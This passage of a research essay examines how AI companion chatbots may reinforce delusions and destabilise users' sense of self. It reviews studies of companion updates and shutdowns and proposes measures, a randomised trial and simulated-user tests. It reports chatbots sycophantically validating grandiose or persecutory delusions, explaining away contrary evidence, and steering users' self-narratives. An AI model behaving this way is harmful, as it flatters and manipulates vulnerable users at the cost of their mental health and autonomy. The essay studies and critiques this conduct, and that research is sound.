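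Some recent cases fit the second possibility better. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 case report by Pierre and colleagues about a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital but relapsed some months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulants. She was also still using chatbots heavily. With so many possible causes, one case can't show what the chatbot contributed.

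Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom chatbots may have harmed. But millions of people use chatbots, and some would develop psychosis in any given month even if chatbots were harmless.

*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) comes closest to claiming that chatbots cause delusions. In it, Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and a student named Ramos describe a man, never mentally ill before, whom a chatbot persuaded that his world was a simulation. They think chatbots' tendency to validate users helps people with everyday problems but endangers people who need someone to question their beliefs.

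The review describes itself as "necessarily anecdotal", and much of it relies on news reports. It says that someone "stress tested" Replika by telling it he meant to kill the Queen, but the BBC report it cites was about a man who really wanted to kill her, evidently Chail. The man who believed in the simulation is a better example of causation, although a person with no diagnosis can still be vulnerable.

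I think the evidence best supports the view that chatbots can reinforce delusions and perhaps trigger them, but doesn't settle whether they cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Moore and colleagues refer to a theory of psychosis in which an idea that matters too much to someone is more likely to become a delusion if others validate it and nobody tests it against reality. If this is right, reinforcement is more worrying than it sounds, because an agreeable chatbot validates such ideas without testing them.

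Rates of illness could help decide between the three possibilities. If chatbots only affect the content of delusions, more patients will talk about chatbots but no more people will fall ill. If they cause delusions, first episodes of psychosis should become more common in groups that take up heavy use, after allowing for other differences between groups. If they trigger episodes in people who would have fallen ill later, the average age at first episode should fall.

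### How a delusion can make someone surer who they are

A grandiose delusion can make a person's sense of self more stable. The man who wrote as a prophet had a calling, and he could see anything that had gone wrong in his life as preparation for it. He might well have scored high on Liu and colleagues' clarity questions.

Sharma and colleagues found a group of conversations in which users said they were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". The users then built on each reply with more elaborate accounts of themselves. In a similar group of conversations about persecution, users treated everything that happened as further proof that someone was targeting them. Both kinds of story are coherent and become more coherent as they grow.

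They are also rigid. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, as Moore and colleagues quote it, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Applied to a person's account of who they are, this is very nearly the definition of a rigid self-narrative. Chatbots can contribute to the rigidity directly. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against a user's preferred story.

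Whether the chatbot has also redirected the story depends on where it came from. Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, so that part was his own. If a user asks a passing question about physics and the chatbot tells him he has made a historic discovery, that story came from the chatbot. Many cases probably fall in between, as when a user has a hunch, the chatbot calls it important, and he returns the next day with a bigger one. Neither could have produced the final story alone, though he may sincerely say that it was his from the start.

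A person's sense of self may still be unstable before or after a delusion. Someone who has lost a job or a marriage may adopt a grand identity because it ends months of not knowing who to be. If they later stop believing in it, they lose both their mission and their explanation of the past year. Researchers who met them only during the delusion would record a very clear sense of self.

Other delusions may never provide that certainty. A person who believes a machine controls his thoughts, for example, can hardly feel sure which thoughts are his own. Among ordinary users, the account closest to this insecurity comes from one of Bhat's respondents, who said Character.AI made them feel as if they were dissociating from reality. They felt that it had become their real life, and that school was just time spent waiting to get back to it.

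## What happens when a companion is changed or withdrawn

When a company changes or closes a companion, it affects thousands of users on the same day, at a time none of them chose. It is hard to tell from surveys whether chatbots make people unsure of themselves or whether people who already feel unsure seek out chatbots. That problem is smaller here, because someone who becomes confused the day after an update was already using the companion. These events are therefore the closest thing to a direct test of whether a person's ontological security can depend on a companion.

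If the theory is right, an update that ends Ruth's nightly conversations without warning could leave her anxious and confused about who she is, as well as sad. Researchers have documented this kind of sadness in detail but have hardly looked for confusion about identity.

### The Replika update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied, "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

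For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made on Replika forums in January and February 2023, before and after an app update. Posts per day quadrupled after the update, from 93 to 374. Based on a language model's labels, about 25% of posts were negative before the update and 38% after it. The negative share barely moved in the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise.

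The team later added ChatGPT forums from the weeks around August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, reports that across 54,861 posts, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. The earlier version of the research gave a starting figure of 25% for Replika, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

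These percentages describe the forums as a whole, so the negative share can rise even if nobody who was already posting feels any worse. A fourfold increase in posts will include some from people who seldom post and have come to complain. Many people were also complaining as dissatisfied customers. In the 2024 paper, posts with signs of mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, while posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

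Some of them did show real distress, though. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the model had labelled as sad, and judged that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether. In the larger dataset, about 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, as did 15% of the ChatGPT posts. De Freitas told Boles that these mentions are not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users probably react more strongly than the average person.

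### Whose identity changed

De Freitas and colleagues attribute these reactions to "identity discontinuity", users' impression that the companion is no longer the same one. The term does not refer to users losing track of who they are.

The researchers tested this explanation by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected them. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning was 8 for the unchanged companion and 51 for the cold one. When the company offered to bring back the old version, expected mourning fell to 39 for the cold companion but rose to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

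A second experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to improvements. Participants thought better language skills would make a companion noticeably different (46 points, against 18 for an unchanged one), but they expected to mourn the old one only a little more (21 against 14). Expected mourning rose to 40 if the update also let the companion be in love with more than 600 other users at once. People can apparently accept a companion that has changed a good deal if it still treats them as it did before. This gives some support to Mitzen's emphasis on relationships, since participants expected to mourn much more when the update changed their place in the relationship.

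None of these experiments measured the user's own identity. The nearest measure comes from a survey in which De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. Participants rated whether they would mourn each loss and whether "life would have less meaning for me", and the researchers treated both answers as measures of mourning. Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite app, car, brand, voice assistant or game character. A loss of meaning is closer to a loss of self than sadness is, but a widower may find life less meaningful and still know who he is. These participants were also only predicting how they would feel.

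### The loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within days, after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% expressed reliance on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another said that GPT-4o meant "continuity, trust, and healing". "Continuity" is a term used in discussions of ontological security, but this user was describing what the model provided and did not claim to have lost their own continuity. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai notes that people who protest in public may exaggerate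 their feelings for effect.

Another explanation Lai offers for some of the anger is reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom. Among posts that described the change as forced, 52% framed it as a matter of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The language of grief was about equally common in both groups. The first group had only 31 posts, so the 52% figure is rough. Still, users can be furious that a company has overruled them without feeling less sure of who they are.

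Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts using the hashtag up to March 2026, a period that covers both withdrawals. Users argued about what they had gained from long use of GPT-4o, whether its replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had behaved reasonably. Wu studied what people said about the model and what they demanded, so the analysis shows little about how they saw themselves.

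*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) is more closely related to users' self-concepts. The researchers interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed almost 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. Participants found changes made by the company more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. A few interviewees also said AI had helped them recognise or understand their own autism or ADHD.

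Retiring a companion would be a good test of whether the beliefs users formed about themselves with its help are their own. Suppose a woman comes to see herself as autistic through conversations with GPT-4o. If she still does a year after the model is retired, and can explain why from her own life, it helped her reach an understanding that is now hers. If she drops the idea as soon as a newer model's replies cast doubt on it, she was relying on whichever model she was using. An update can therefore change how a user understands herself, as well as make her less sure of it.

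### Living with the possibility of loss

Some users worry about losing a companion before it happens. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* interviewed 25 Chinese-speaking users, who described doubts about whether the technology and the company's policies would let the relationship last. The paper calls this structural uncertainty. When the system kept blocking a companion's messages, one participant compared her to a girlfriend who "just disappears out of nowhere". Another participant created a shy male friend on the app Xingye, and he became steadily more flirtatious although she had not changed his settings. She stopped using the app and felt she had lost a close friend.

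If people need dependable routines, they can't safely rely on a companion that might change overnight, but users who know this may rely on it less. One participant's friendship with ChatGPT became a romance, then returned to friendship after a technical failure. That participant came to regard uncertainty as "a small good thing", which is close to what Mitzen means by healthy basic trust. Another found retraining new companions so tiring that she gave up on AI relationships.

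Several participants also doubted their own feelings. One asked, "Am I just deceiving myself?" Another wondered whether people in these relationships fall in love with the AI or with themselves. The researchers link such doubts to sycophancy, since a companion that always agrees can seem like a mirror. These self-doubts are narrow. A user could be unsure whether she loves a chatbot and still be certain that she is loyal, musical and good at her job.

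### Closures

Knox and colleagues discuss "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a company will stop supporting a companion. They suggest that closures could cause grief, depression and feelings of abandonment, lead people to spend time and money trying to save their companions, and leave them feeling deceived. They think a closure could also contribute to a suicide if someone had relied on the companion for therapeutic support. They do not list an unstable sense of self among these harms. They also argue that companions that never end can trap people in a sense of duty. If both hypotheses are right, how a relationship ends may matter more than whether it ends.

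There is good evidence that users grieve for their companions and try to save them. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) questioned 58 users of the companion app Soulmate in the days before and after it closed. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by copying the companion's persona to recreate it elsewhere. Reactions varied a good deal, and according to Syracuse University, where Banks works, a few users said only that they were disappointed.

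Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 Reddit posts on the end of such relationships. They found that people's reactions depended less on what had happened than on how they interpreted it. Users who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who thought they could reverse it kept trying. One repeatedly fed old conversations into a chatbot to revive a companion, knowing that it would "glitch, and die again". (The researchers' own summary table lists repeated attempts at repair for both groups, so the contrast may be weaker than they suggest.)

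Users who kept trying were not being unreasonable, because Replika and OpenAI had both restored what they took away. Their persistence looks like Mitzen's rigid basic trust, but this explanation is simpler.

More closures have followed, often for safety reasons. Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat after a fourteen-year-old user's suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but report that some users called it "absolute hell". Teenagers may be the group most likely to be unsettled by such a loss, because they are still working out who they are. It would also be hardest in teenagers to show that the loss was the cause, because how they describe themselves changes anyway.

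China's new rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, reported that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao both dropped their companion features that day. Qwen shut its feature down immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before permanently deleting them on 15 October.

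Qwen's and Doubao's users lost companions in the same country because of the same rules, but only Doubao's users had time to prepare. Researchers could use this difference to test whether the abruptness of a loss damages a person's sense of self. If it does, Qwen's users should have been more confused about themselves than Doubao's. The comparison would be imperfect, since the two apps may attract different people and some characters may have changed in the move.

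It would still be better than comparing Replika's update with the launch of GPT-5. Replika gave no warning, OpenAI had advertised its launch, and negative posts rose more on the Replika forums. But that may be because Replika is a more intimate product and its users had experienced something like a sexual rejection. An experiment cited in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) found that people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Ordinary grief could explain that result as well as the theory does, because warning makes most losses easier to bear.

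### Telling a damaged sense of self from grief

Most people who lose a partner, a pet or a hobby stay sure of who they are. Comparing the loss of an AI companion with these losses helps show what would be unusual about it.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) lists several differences from bereavement. No illness precedes the loss, contact does not taper off, and all users lose the companion at once. The paper also says that reunion is impossible, which was not true of GPT-4o in August 2025. A more important difference is that other people may not accept the grief as legitimate, so users hide it. A widow's friends talk to her about her husband and about the kind of wife she was. If Ruth is too embarrassed to tell her sister about the companion, she has lost a listener and has nobody to help her fit the loss into her life story.

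Bereaved people also often say that part of them has gone, or that they don't know who they are without the person who died, so some confusion about who they are is a normal part of grief. To show that losing an AI companion does special damage, researchers would have to find deeper or longer-lasting confusion in people who lost one than in people who are equally sad about another loss.

Unlike a death, a breakup usually involves rejection. A Replika user whose companion suddenly refused him might conclude that he is unlovable, even though the refusal came from a filter Luka had added after an order from an Italian regulator. That conclusion would change his self-concept, but he might be entirely certain of it. Low self-esteem after an update is therefore no evidence of an unstable self-narrative.

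The closure of an online game is the best comparison for separating the effects of losing a companion from those of losing a routine. Knox and colleagues mention Pet Society, which Electronic Arts shut down in 2013 despite protests from people who still looked after virtual pets in it. Its players lost a daily habit and something they cared for, but not a source of opinions about themselves. In De Freitas and colleagues' survey, users expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite game character, but they expected to mourn Replika more. So the bond seems to involve more than enjoying a product. De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask whether either loss would leave users confused about themselves.

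Suppose an update deletes everything Ruth's companion had stored, and that night it greets her with "Tell me a little about yourself." If she is grieving, the question will hurt, but she will be able to answer it. If she depended on the companion for a stable sense of self, she may be unable to answer, or may give a different answer every night.

| | Ordinary grief | Damaged sense of self |
|---|---|---|
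| What the distress is about | The companion and the time spent with it | The user's own traits, values or past |
| The user's life story | Stays much the same, with a loss added | Changes from week to week or stops making sense to her |
| Who suffers most | Those who were most attached | Among equally attached users, those with few other people who confirm their story |
| If the companion comes back | She feels relieved | She also becomes sure of who she is again |

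No single row would be enough to show that a user's sense of self had been destabilised. People who are very upset give muddled answers to all sorts of questions, so a muddled life story in the first week after the companion is changed or withdrawn is weak evidence. Recovery when the companion returned would be stronger evidence, but only if the user's certainty about herself rose by more than her improved mood could explain.

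The studies described here measured mourning, mood, attachment and protest, and none of those measures would reveal this pattern. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which the end of one-sided bonds disrupted people's identities, but they sorted the posts they studied by other features, such as how human the companion seemed and whom the user blamed.

They do quote one post that might fit. A married man had spent more and more of his time in an app where he was a prince and a female knight protected him. He uninstalled it for his wife and children, and afterwards felt "empty" and "broken". He could simply have been missing the knight, but he had also given up being the prince, who had a freedom he didn't always feel in the rest of his life.

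## How changes in the self could be measured over months

If an update to her AI companion leaves Ruth unsure who she is, her confusion is hard to interpret without a record of how she described herself before the update and before she had a companion. A long-horizon evaluation, which follows a real or simulated user across many sessions over weeks or months, could provide that record.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call on language-model researchers to build such tests. They want measures of how people change as they use a chatbot, collections of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that reduce harms that develop slowly. They propose treating the chatbot as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial, and measuring its effects with scales psychologists already use on people. Their examples include scales for personality, loneliness,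 values and well-being, but not self-concept clarity, so researchers studying the self would first have to choose their instruments.

### The Self-Concept Clarity Scale

The obvious measure is a questionnaire that Campbell and colleagues published in 1996. People rate how much they agree with 12 statements, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and their score is usually the average. Agreeing with "I have a clear sense of who I am and what I am" raises the score, while agreeing with "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another" lowers it.

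Manchiraju (2026), in *Self-concept clarity*, reviews research on the scale and finds it reliable in the narrow sense that it gives consistent results. Its internal consistency, or how well a person's answers to the 12 statements fit together, is typically 0.80 to 0.90 out of 1. Scores are also fairly stable over weeks and months. *Shape of the self-concept clarity change during group psychotherapy predicts the outcome* cites a correlation of 0.92 between scores three months apart, but this is based on about 25 people, so the true correlation could easily be nearer 0.8.

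The scale's main weakness is that it relies on self-report. As Manchiraju points out, a person who is confused about who she is may not be able to say how confused she is, and a low mood can affect her answers. The scale also gives one overall score, which would not show that Ruth might be very clear about who she is as a teacher and quite unclear about who she was as a wife. According to *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making*, agreement lowers the score on ten of the 12 statements, so someone who tends to agree with whatever she reads will seem confused.

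The scale is much better at detecting changes in groups than in individuals. *Constructing a self* reports an average score of 3.13 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, of 0.76. A large trial could detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.15 points, which is roughly what would happen if everyone answered two of the 12 statements one step differently. But given the scale's reliability, Ruth's score would have to change by about 0.7 to 0.9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

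Researchers should also use the scale more than twice. If Ruth's clarity fell in March and recovered by June, measurements in only January and June would miss the drop. That could matter, because in the group therapy study, how clarity changed over time predicted how well patients did. Manchiraju adds that short-term fluctuation is normal, but that lasting or pronounced confusion goes with psychological problems.

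### Trait ratings and life stories

Repeated trait ratings can show whether a person's self-concept is steady and which way it is moving. Suppose Ruth rates her loyalty at 80, 82, 78 and 80 out of 100 in four successive weeks, and another user rates hers at 95, 60, 92 and 73. Both average 80, but only the second user's view of herself is unsteady. A drift in ratings towards the companion's own traits, or towards what it says about the user, suggests redirection.

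People answer questionnaires more consistently with practice, as Izuma and Kakinuma showed, and this could hide growing instability in their sense of self. A study therefore needs a comparison group that fills in the same questionnaires just as often. Measuring the main personality traits is also a poor substitute for assessing how coherently people tell their life stories. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports only weak correlations between the two among Chinese, Māori and European teenagers in New Zealand.

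In a life-story interview, a person describes the main periods and turning points of her life, and trained coders then rate the transcript. *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey* used three seven-point scales for coherence:

- Temporal coherence is how easily a listener can follow the order of events. At the bottom of the scale, "one can never tell when and in what order something occurred".
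- Causal-motivational coherence is how well the story explains the way experiences shaped the narrator's life and personality.
- Thematic coherence is how well the different parts of the story connect.

Coders' agreement on these scales ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

The causal-motivational scale may be the most useful for studying companions, because it can help separate an unstable story from a revised one. *Impaired coherence of life narratives of patients with schizophrenia* distinguishes remarks that explain a change in the narrator from those that express a lasting trait, such as "I've always been a shy person". If Ruth calls herself timid in January and brave in June, and can say what happened in between, her story has changed without losing continuity. If she can't explain the difference, or doesn't notice it, her story may have become unstable.

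The title of the study in Turkey and Germany indicates that coherence scores differ between cultures. A low score may therefore reflect how people in a particular place tell stories, so it is safer to compare Ruth with her earlier self than with a norm. She may also tell her story better the third time because of practice. She should tell it aloud with her companion switched off, because otherwise the coders might be rating text the chatbot wrote.

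Researchers also code stories for agency, which is different from authorship. In *Can a Commercial Video Game Prevent Depression?*, a randomised trial, participants wrote roughly five lines each on a high point, a low point and a turning point. Coders gave points for agency if, for example, the writer achieved something or gained control of her life. They could also give a point if she felt empowered by an authority figure. So if Ruth wrote that her companion had shown her how strong she was, she could score higher for agency while losing authorship.

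Coders in that trial agreed only moderately about agency (0.58). Agreement was better in *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples*, at 0.70 for agency and 0.84 for how people made meaning of events. Training probably improves agreement. In *Autobiographical Meaning Making Protects the Sense of Self-Continuity Past Forced Migration*, pairs of coders practised on 15 life stories until their agreement exceeded 0.70, and the research assistants did not know the study's hypotheses. In a trial of AI companions, coders should also not know which participants had one.

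These ratings will all miss a redirected story that is well told, so coders also need to record its content. *The development of narrative identity* describes a scheme that includes a rating, from 0 to 3, of how well a narrator links an event to larger themes in her life. Researchers could ask Ruth about leaving music college at every interview and record both the theme she links it to and how well she makes the link. A change from "my nerve failed" to "I gave it up for my mother" would then appear in the data even if her coherence score stayed the same.

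### Scales of ontological security

A direct measure of ontological security would be ideal, but existing scales don't measure whether people have a continuous sense of self. Callejo (2016), in *Buscando determinantes de la seguridad ontológica en la España de la crisis*, built a scale from a telephone survey of 2,408 Spanish adults during an economic crisis. Its 30 items cover how much people worry about issues such as climate change, pensions and epidemics, how exposed they feel to dangers such as robbery, and whether they agree with fatalistic statements such as "what will be, will be". The scale has good internal consistency (0.874), but someone could lose their sense of who they are without their score changing, if their worries, sense of danger and fatalism stayed the same.

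Callejo had planned for the scale to include questions about trust in particular people and professions, since Giddens regards trust as the basis of ontological security. Callejo dropped them because people who reported more of this trust tended to score as less secure. Callejo suggests that the scale may pick up self-reliance, and that some trust reflects need, as when someone who fears a fire trusts firefighters. However, people who agreed that most others can be trusted scored as more secure. The survey can't show whether Giddens's account of trust is too simple or the scale measures something other than his concept.

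Housing researchers have used the idea of ontological security since the 1980s, often to argue that owning a home makes people feel secure. Craig Gurney of the University of Glasgow, in the Housing Studies Association's *Ontological security a term of contradictions*, complains that these researchers rely on proxies and rarely ask whether the proxies measure ontological security or something else, such as attachment to a place. Researchers studying companions could easily make the same mistake. If they used feeling safe with a chatbot as a proxy, the most dependent users might look the most secure.

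A better approach would be to write new items about continuity, such as "I feel like the same person I was a year ago", and test them against the theory. It predicts that after an update, scores will fall most among users who cling to their routines and have few other people to confirm their stories. If scores only followed mood, the new items would be no better than the old ones.

### Friends' ratings and questions about authorship

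Ruth's sister could rate her on the same traits and explain why Ruth left college, which would show whether someone who knows her well recognises her new account. Manchiraju notes that studies of clarity seldom use ratings from people close to the participant. Such ratings are especially relevant here because an agreeable companion could make a user's sense of self clearer but less accurate.

Friends and family can be wrong too. In the earlier example, the family of the man who came out at thirty would have rated his old story as the accurate one. A friend may also adopt the new story after hearing it several times, so researchers should ask the friend for examples of what Ruth has done. And if a trial requires every participant to bring a friend, it will exclude isolated people, who are probably most at risk.

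To measure authorship, researchers could check conversation logs to see whether Ruth or the companion first suggested that she puts others first. An interviewer could ask her where the idea came from, what might count against it, and how else she could explain the same events. If the companion suggested it first but Ruth is certain she always thought so, she no longer recognises its influence. But people also forget where good ideas came from, so this alone doesn't prove that she has lost authorship.

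A small experiment could test for deference. The companion and Ruth's sister each offer several interpretations of an episode. Researchers show them to Ruth, naming the source of some chosen at random, and ask how convincing each one is. If she finds the companion's interpretations much more convincing when she knows who suggested them, she is persuaded partly by its authority. This design doesn't require lying to her about who said what.

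Rigidity needs a separate test. An interviewer could show Ruth true evidence against something she believes about herself, perhaps an old letter or her sister's recollection, and see whether she considers it. The interviewer is testing whether any evidence could change her mind, so she needn't change it in response to this evidence, which may be weak.

| Measure | Unstable | Redirected | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
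| Clarity scale | Falls and stays low | Steady or higher | Steady or higher |
| Weekly trait ratings | Swing more from week to week | Drift towards the companion's traits or its view of the user | Hardly change, even after important events |
| Life-story interview | Loses coherence, with changes the user can't explain | Coherent, but with interpretations that came from the companion | Coherent, with the same interpretation every time |
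| Friends' ratings | Friends say she describes herself differently from one week to the next | Friends find her new account unfamiliar | Friends say they can't get her to consider another view |
| Questions on authorship | She accepts whichever interpretation she heard last | She accepts interpretations because the companion offered them | She can't suggest another interpretation |
| Contrary evidence | Her view changes, then changes back | She relies on the companion to tell her what it means | She explains it away |

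A person who has revised her story for good reasons might look redirected on the first four measures, because her clarity has held up, her traits have shifted, she has new interpretations, and her old friends are surprised. She differs from a redirected person in her answers about authorship and in how she handles contrary evidence, so a study that leaves out those two measures can't distinguish growth from redirection. A story can also be both redirected and rigid, and will then show the signs in both of the last two columns.

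### A six-month trial with four groups

These measures would show that people had changed, but only a randomised trial could show whether a companion changed them. The longest controlled study that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted 12 weeks. A six-month trial could recruit adults who were already thinking of trying a companion and randomly assign them to one of four groups, or arms:

- **Default companion:** participants use a companion with its normal settings.
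- **Less affirming companion:** they use the same product, adjusted to agree less readily.
- **Private journal:** they write about their day, for about as long as the others chat.
- **No added use:** they carry on as before and can have the companion when the trial ends.

Comparing the default companion with no added use gives the total effect of offering someone a companion. Writing about oneself can also change a person, so comparing the default companion with the journal shows how much of that effect depends on getting replies. The two companion arms differ only in affirmation, so comparing them would test the worry about constant agreement.

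The less affirming companion should be candid but not hostile, unlike the critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. When Ruth says her husband never asked about her day, this companion might ask, "Was there ever a time when he did?"

Before the trial begins, participants would complete the questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, so that most of the practice effect occurs before the companions are introduced. They would then repeat the clarity scale monthly and the trait ratings weekly. Researchers would conduct life-story interviews, collect friends' ratings and run the tests of authorship and rigidity at the start, after six months and after nine months.

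The last round matters because some participants should stop using their companions at six months. Researchers could randomly choose half of each companion arm to lose access then, with plenty of warning, while the other half kept it until month nine. If Ruth still described leaving college as a sacrifice three months after losing her companion, and could defend that view from her own memories, the interpretation would have become hers. If she went back to her old account while similar users who kept their companions did not, the companion had been sustaining the new one. If she could no longer settle on any account, and this lasted longer than her sadness at losing the companion, her ontological security may have depended on the companion.

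Researchers should compare all participants in their originally assigned groups, including those who stopped using their companion after a week. Counting only those who kept using it would make the companion look better than it is.

Researchers should also compare how widely people's scores vary within each arm, because averages can hide opposite effects. Suppose the default companion makes half its users 0.4 standard deviations clearer about who they are and the other half 0.4 less clear. The average won't change, but the scores will vary more than in the other arms, particularly among people who started with similar scores.

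### How many people the trial would need

The size of a trial depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to be able to detect. They usually express it as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called power) of finding one that exists. For a two-sided test, those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for *n*, the number of people in each arm:

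n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A trial needs about 392 people per arm (15.7 / 0.04) to detect a difference of 0.2. Halving the difference quadruples that number, so detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 per arm.

A measurement at the start reduces these numbers considerably. Much of the variation in people's final scores comes from differences that existed before the trial, and researchers can subtract the part that the starting scores predict. If *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores, the formula becomes:

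n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

The meta-analysis of clarity mentioned earlier found a correlation of 0.75, which makes 1 − r² about 0.44, so the trial needs fewer than half as many people. If the correlation over six months were only 0.5, the trial would need a quarter fewer people.

Participants also drop out. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave US adults a long series of questionnaires. Of the 2,509 who completed the first round, 2,058 finished the fourth about five weeks later, a loss of 18% even though participants received up to $37 each. In the video game trial, only about two thirds of participants provided complete life-story data. The last two columns of this table therefore assume that a third of participants drop out.

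| Difference to detect (d) | Points on the clarity scale | People per arm | With a starting measure (r = 0.75) | Recruits per arm | Recruits for four arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 392 | 172 | 258 | About 1,030 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1,570 | 687 | 1,030 | About 4,120 |

These figures are for one main comparison. Testing three would require a stricter threshold for each and about a third more people. The trial would also need more people if participants didn't stay in their assigned arms. If 30% of those in the no-use arm started using a companion anyway, which is quite possible given how common chatbots are, a true difference of 0.2 would look like 0.14, and the trial would need about twice as many people to detect it.

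Unreliable coding has a similar effect. If two coders' agreement about agency is 0.58, researchers who use one coder's scores need about 1.7 times as many people as they would with a perfect measure. Averaging both coders' scores would reduce that to about 1.4 times.

A trial that could detect a difference of 0.2 in clarity would be smaller than Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, but its length and interviews would make it expensive. Interviewing 1,030 people three times would produce about 3,000 life stories, which a language model could help code. Mitchell and colleagues support developing models that estimate psychological states from what people write, but warn that such estimates are weak unless researchers validate them, and that people may not mention what they feel. Researchers could instead interview a random subset of each arm, though the trial would then detect only larger changes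 in people's stories.

### Testing a companion before release

Companies won't wait nine months for a trial every time they release a new version. It is faster to have the companion talk to simulated users, each of whom needs a biography, people in her life, and events between sessions. The test might run through 60 sessions dated across six imaginary months, using the same memory software as the real product.

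The dates of conversations matter because the same behaviour can mean different things over different periods. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises signs of poor mental health ten times, which may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation but may signal a worsening problem if it happens over ten weekly sessions. Language models are often bad at judging how much time has passed. Long histories can also change how a model behaves. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nicholls and colleagues in which accumulated conversation alone led models to give delusional replies.

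A second model would score the companion's behaviour, and people would check a sample of the scores. The model would record how often the companion tells users who they are. "You always put others first" is a flat claim about Ruth's character, whereas "You put your mother first that time. Is that typical?" leaves the judgement to her. Scorers could also count how often the companion changes a user's account of their past or discourages them from asking other people. Scorers should divide each count by the number of opportunities, so that a companion doesn't look worse just because it says more.

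Testers could check for selective recall by planting evidence. In session 3, the simulated user mentions that she once refused to speak to a neighbour for a year. In session 40, she says that she has never put herself first. A balanced companion might ask about the neighbour, while one that recalls only what fits its view of her would agree. Testers could also compare the companion's stored notes with the transcripts and count how many of its own interpretations it has recorded as facts about the user.

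Shen and colleagues' 30-day simulations are a step in this direction. But Mitchell and colleagues say that most simulators cover only a few sessions, and that longer simulated stories become unrealistic. Simulated users can also reproduce stereotypes, and they won't reveal risks that are absent from their training data. Two agreeable models may reinforce each other's responses in a way that a tired human user would not.

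Researchers have begun to check simulated people against real ones. Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" by giving models a real person's answers to hundreds of questions, then used them to predict that person's answers to other questions. They compared the twins' accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers, because no simulation should predict a person better than she predicts herself. That consistency was about 82% on their measure. They also cite an earlier study in which simulated people reproduced real people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

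The data could help in building simulated companion users because they include the clarity scale and measures of anxiety and depression. But a model that accurately reproduces a person's survey answers may not talk like that person or change as they would over six months. Participants also completed the clarity scale only once, so the data don't measure how scores normally change.

A simulated user can test a companion's conduct if she prompts the same behaviour from it as a real user would, even if she doesn't change realistically herself. Researchers could check this by giving a simulator the first half of each donated conversation and having it continue with the same companion. If the companion makes flat claims about users' character twice as often to the simulated users as it did to the real ones, the test exaggerates the problem.

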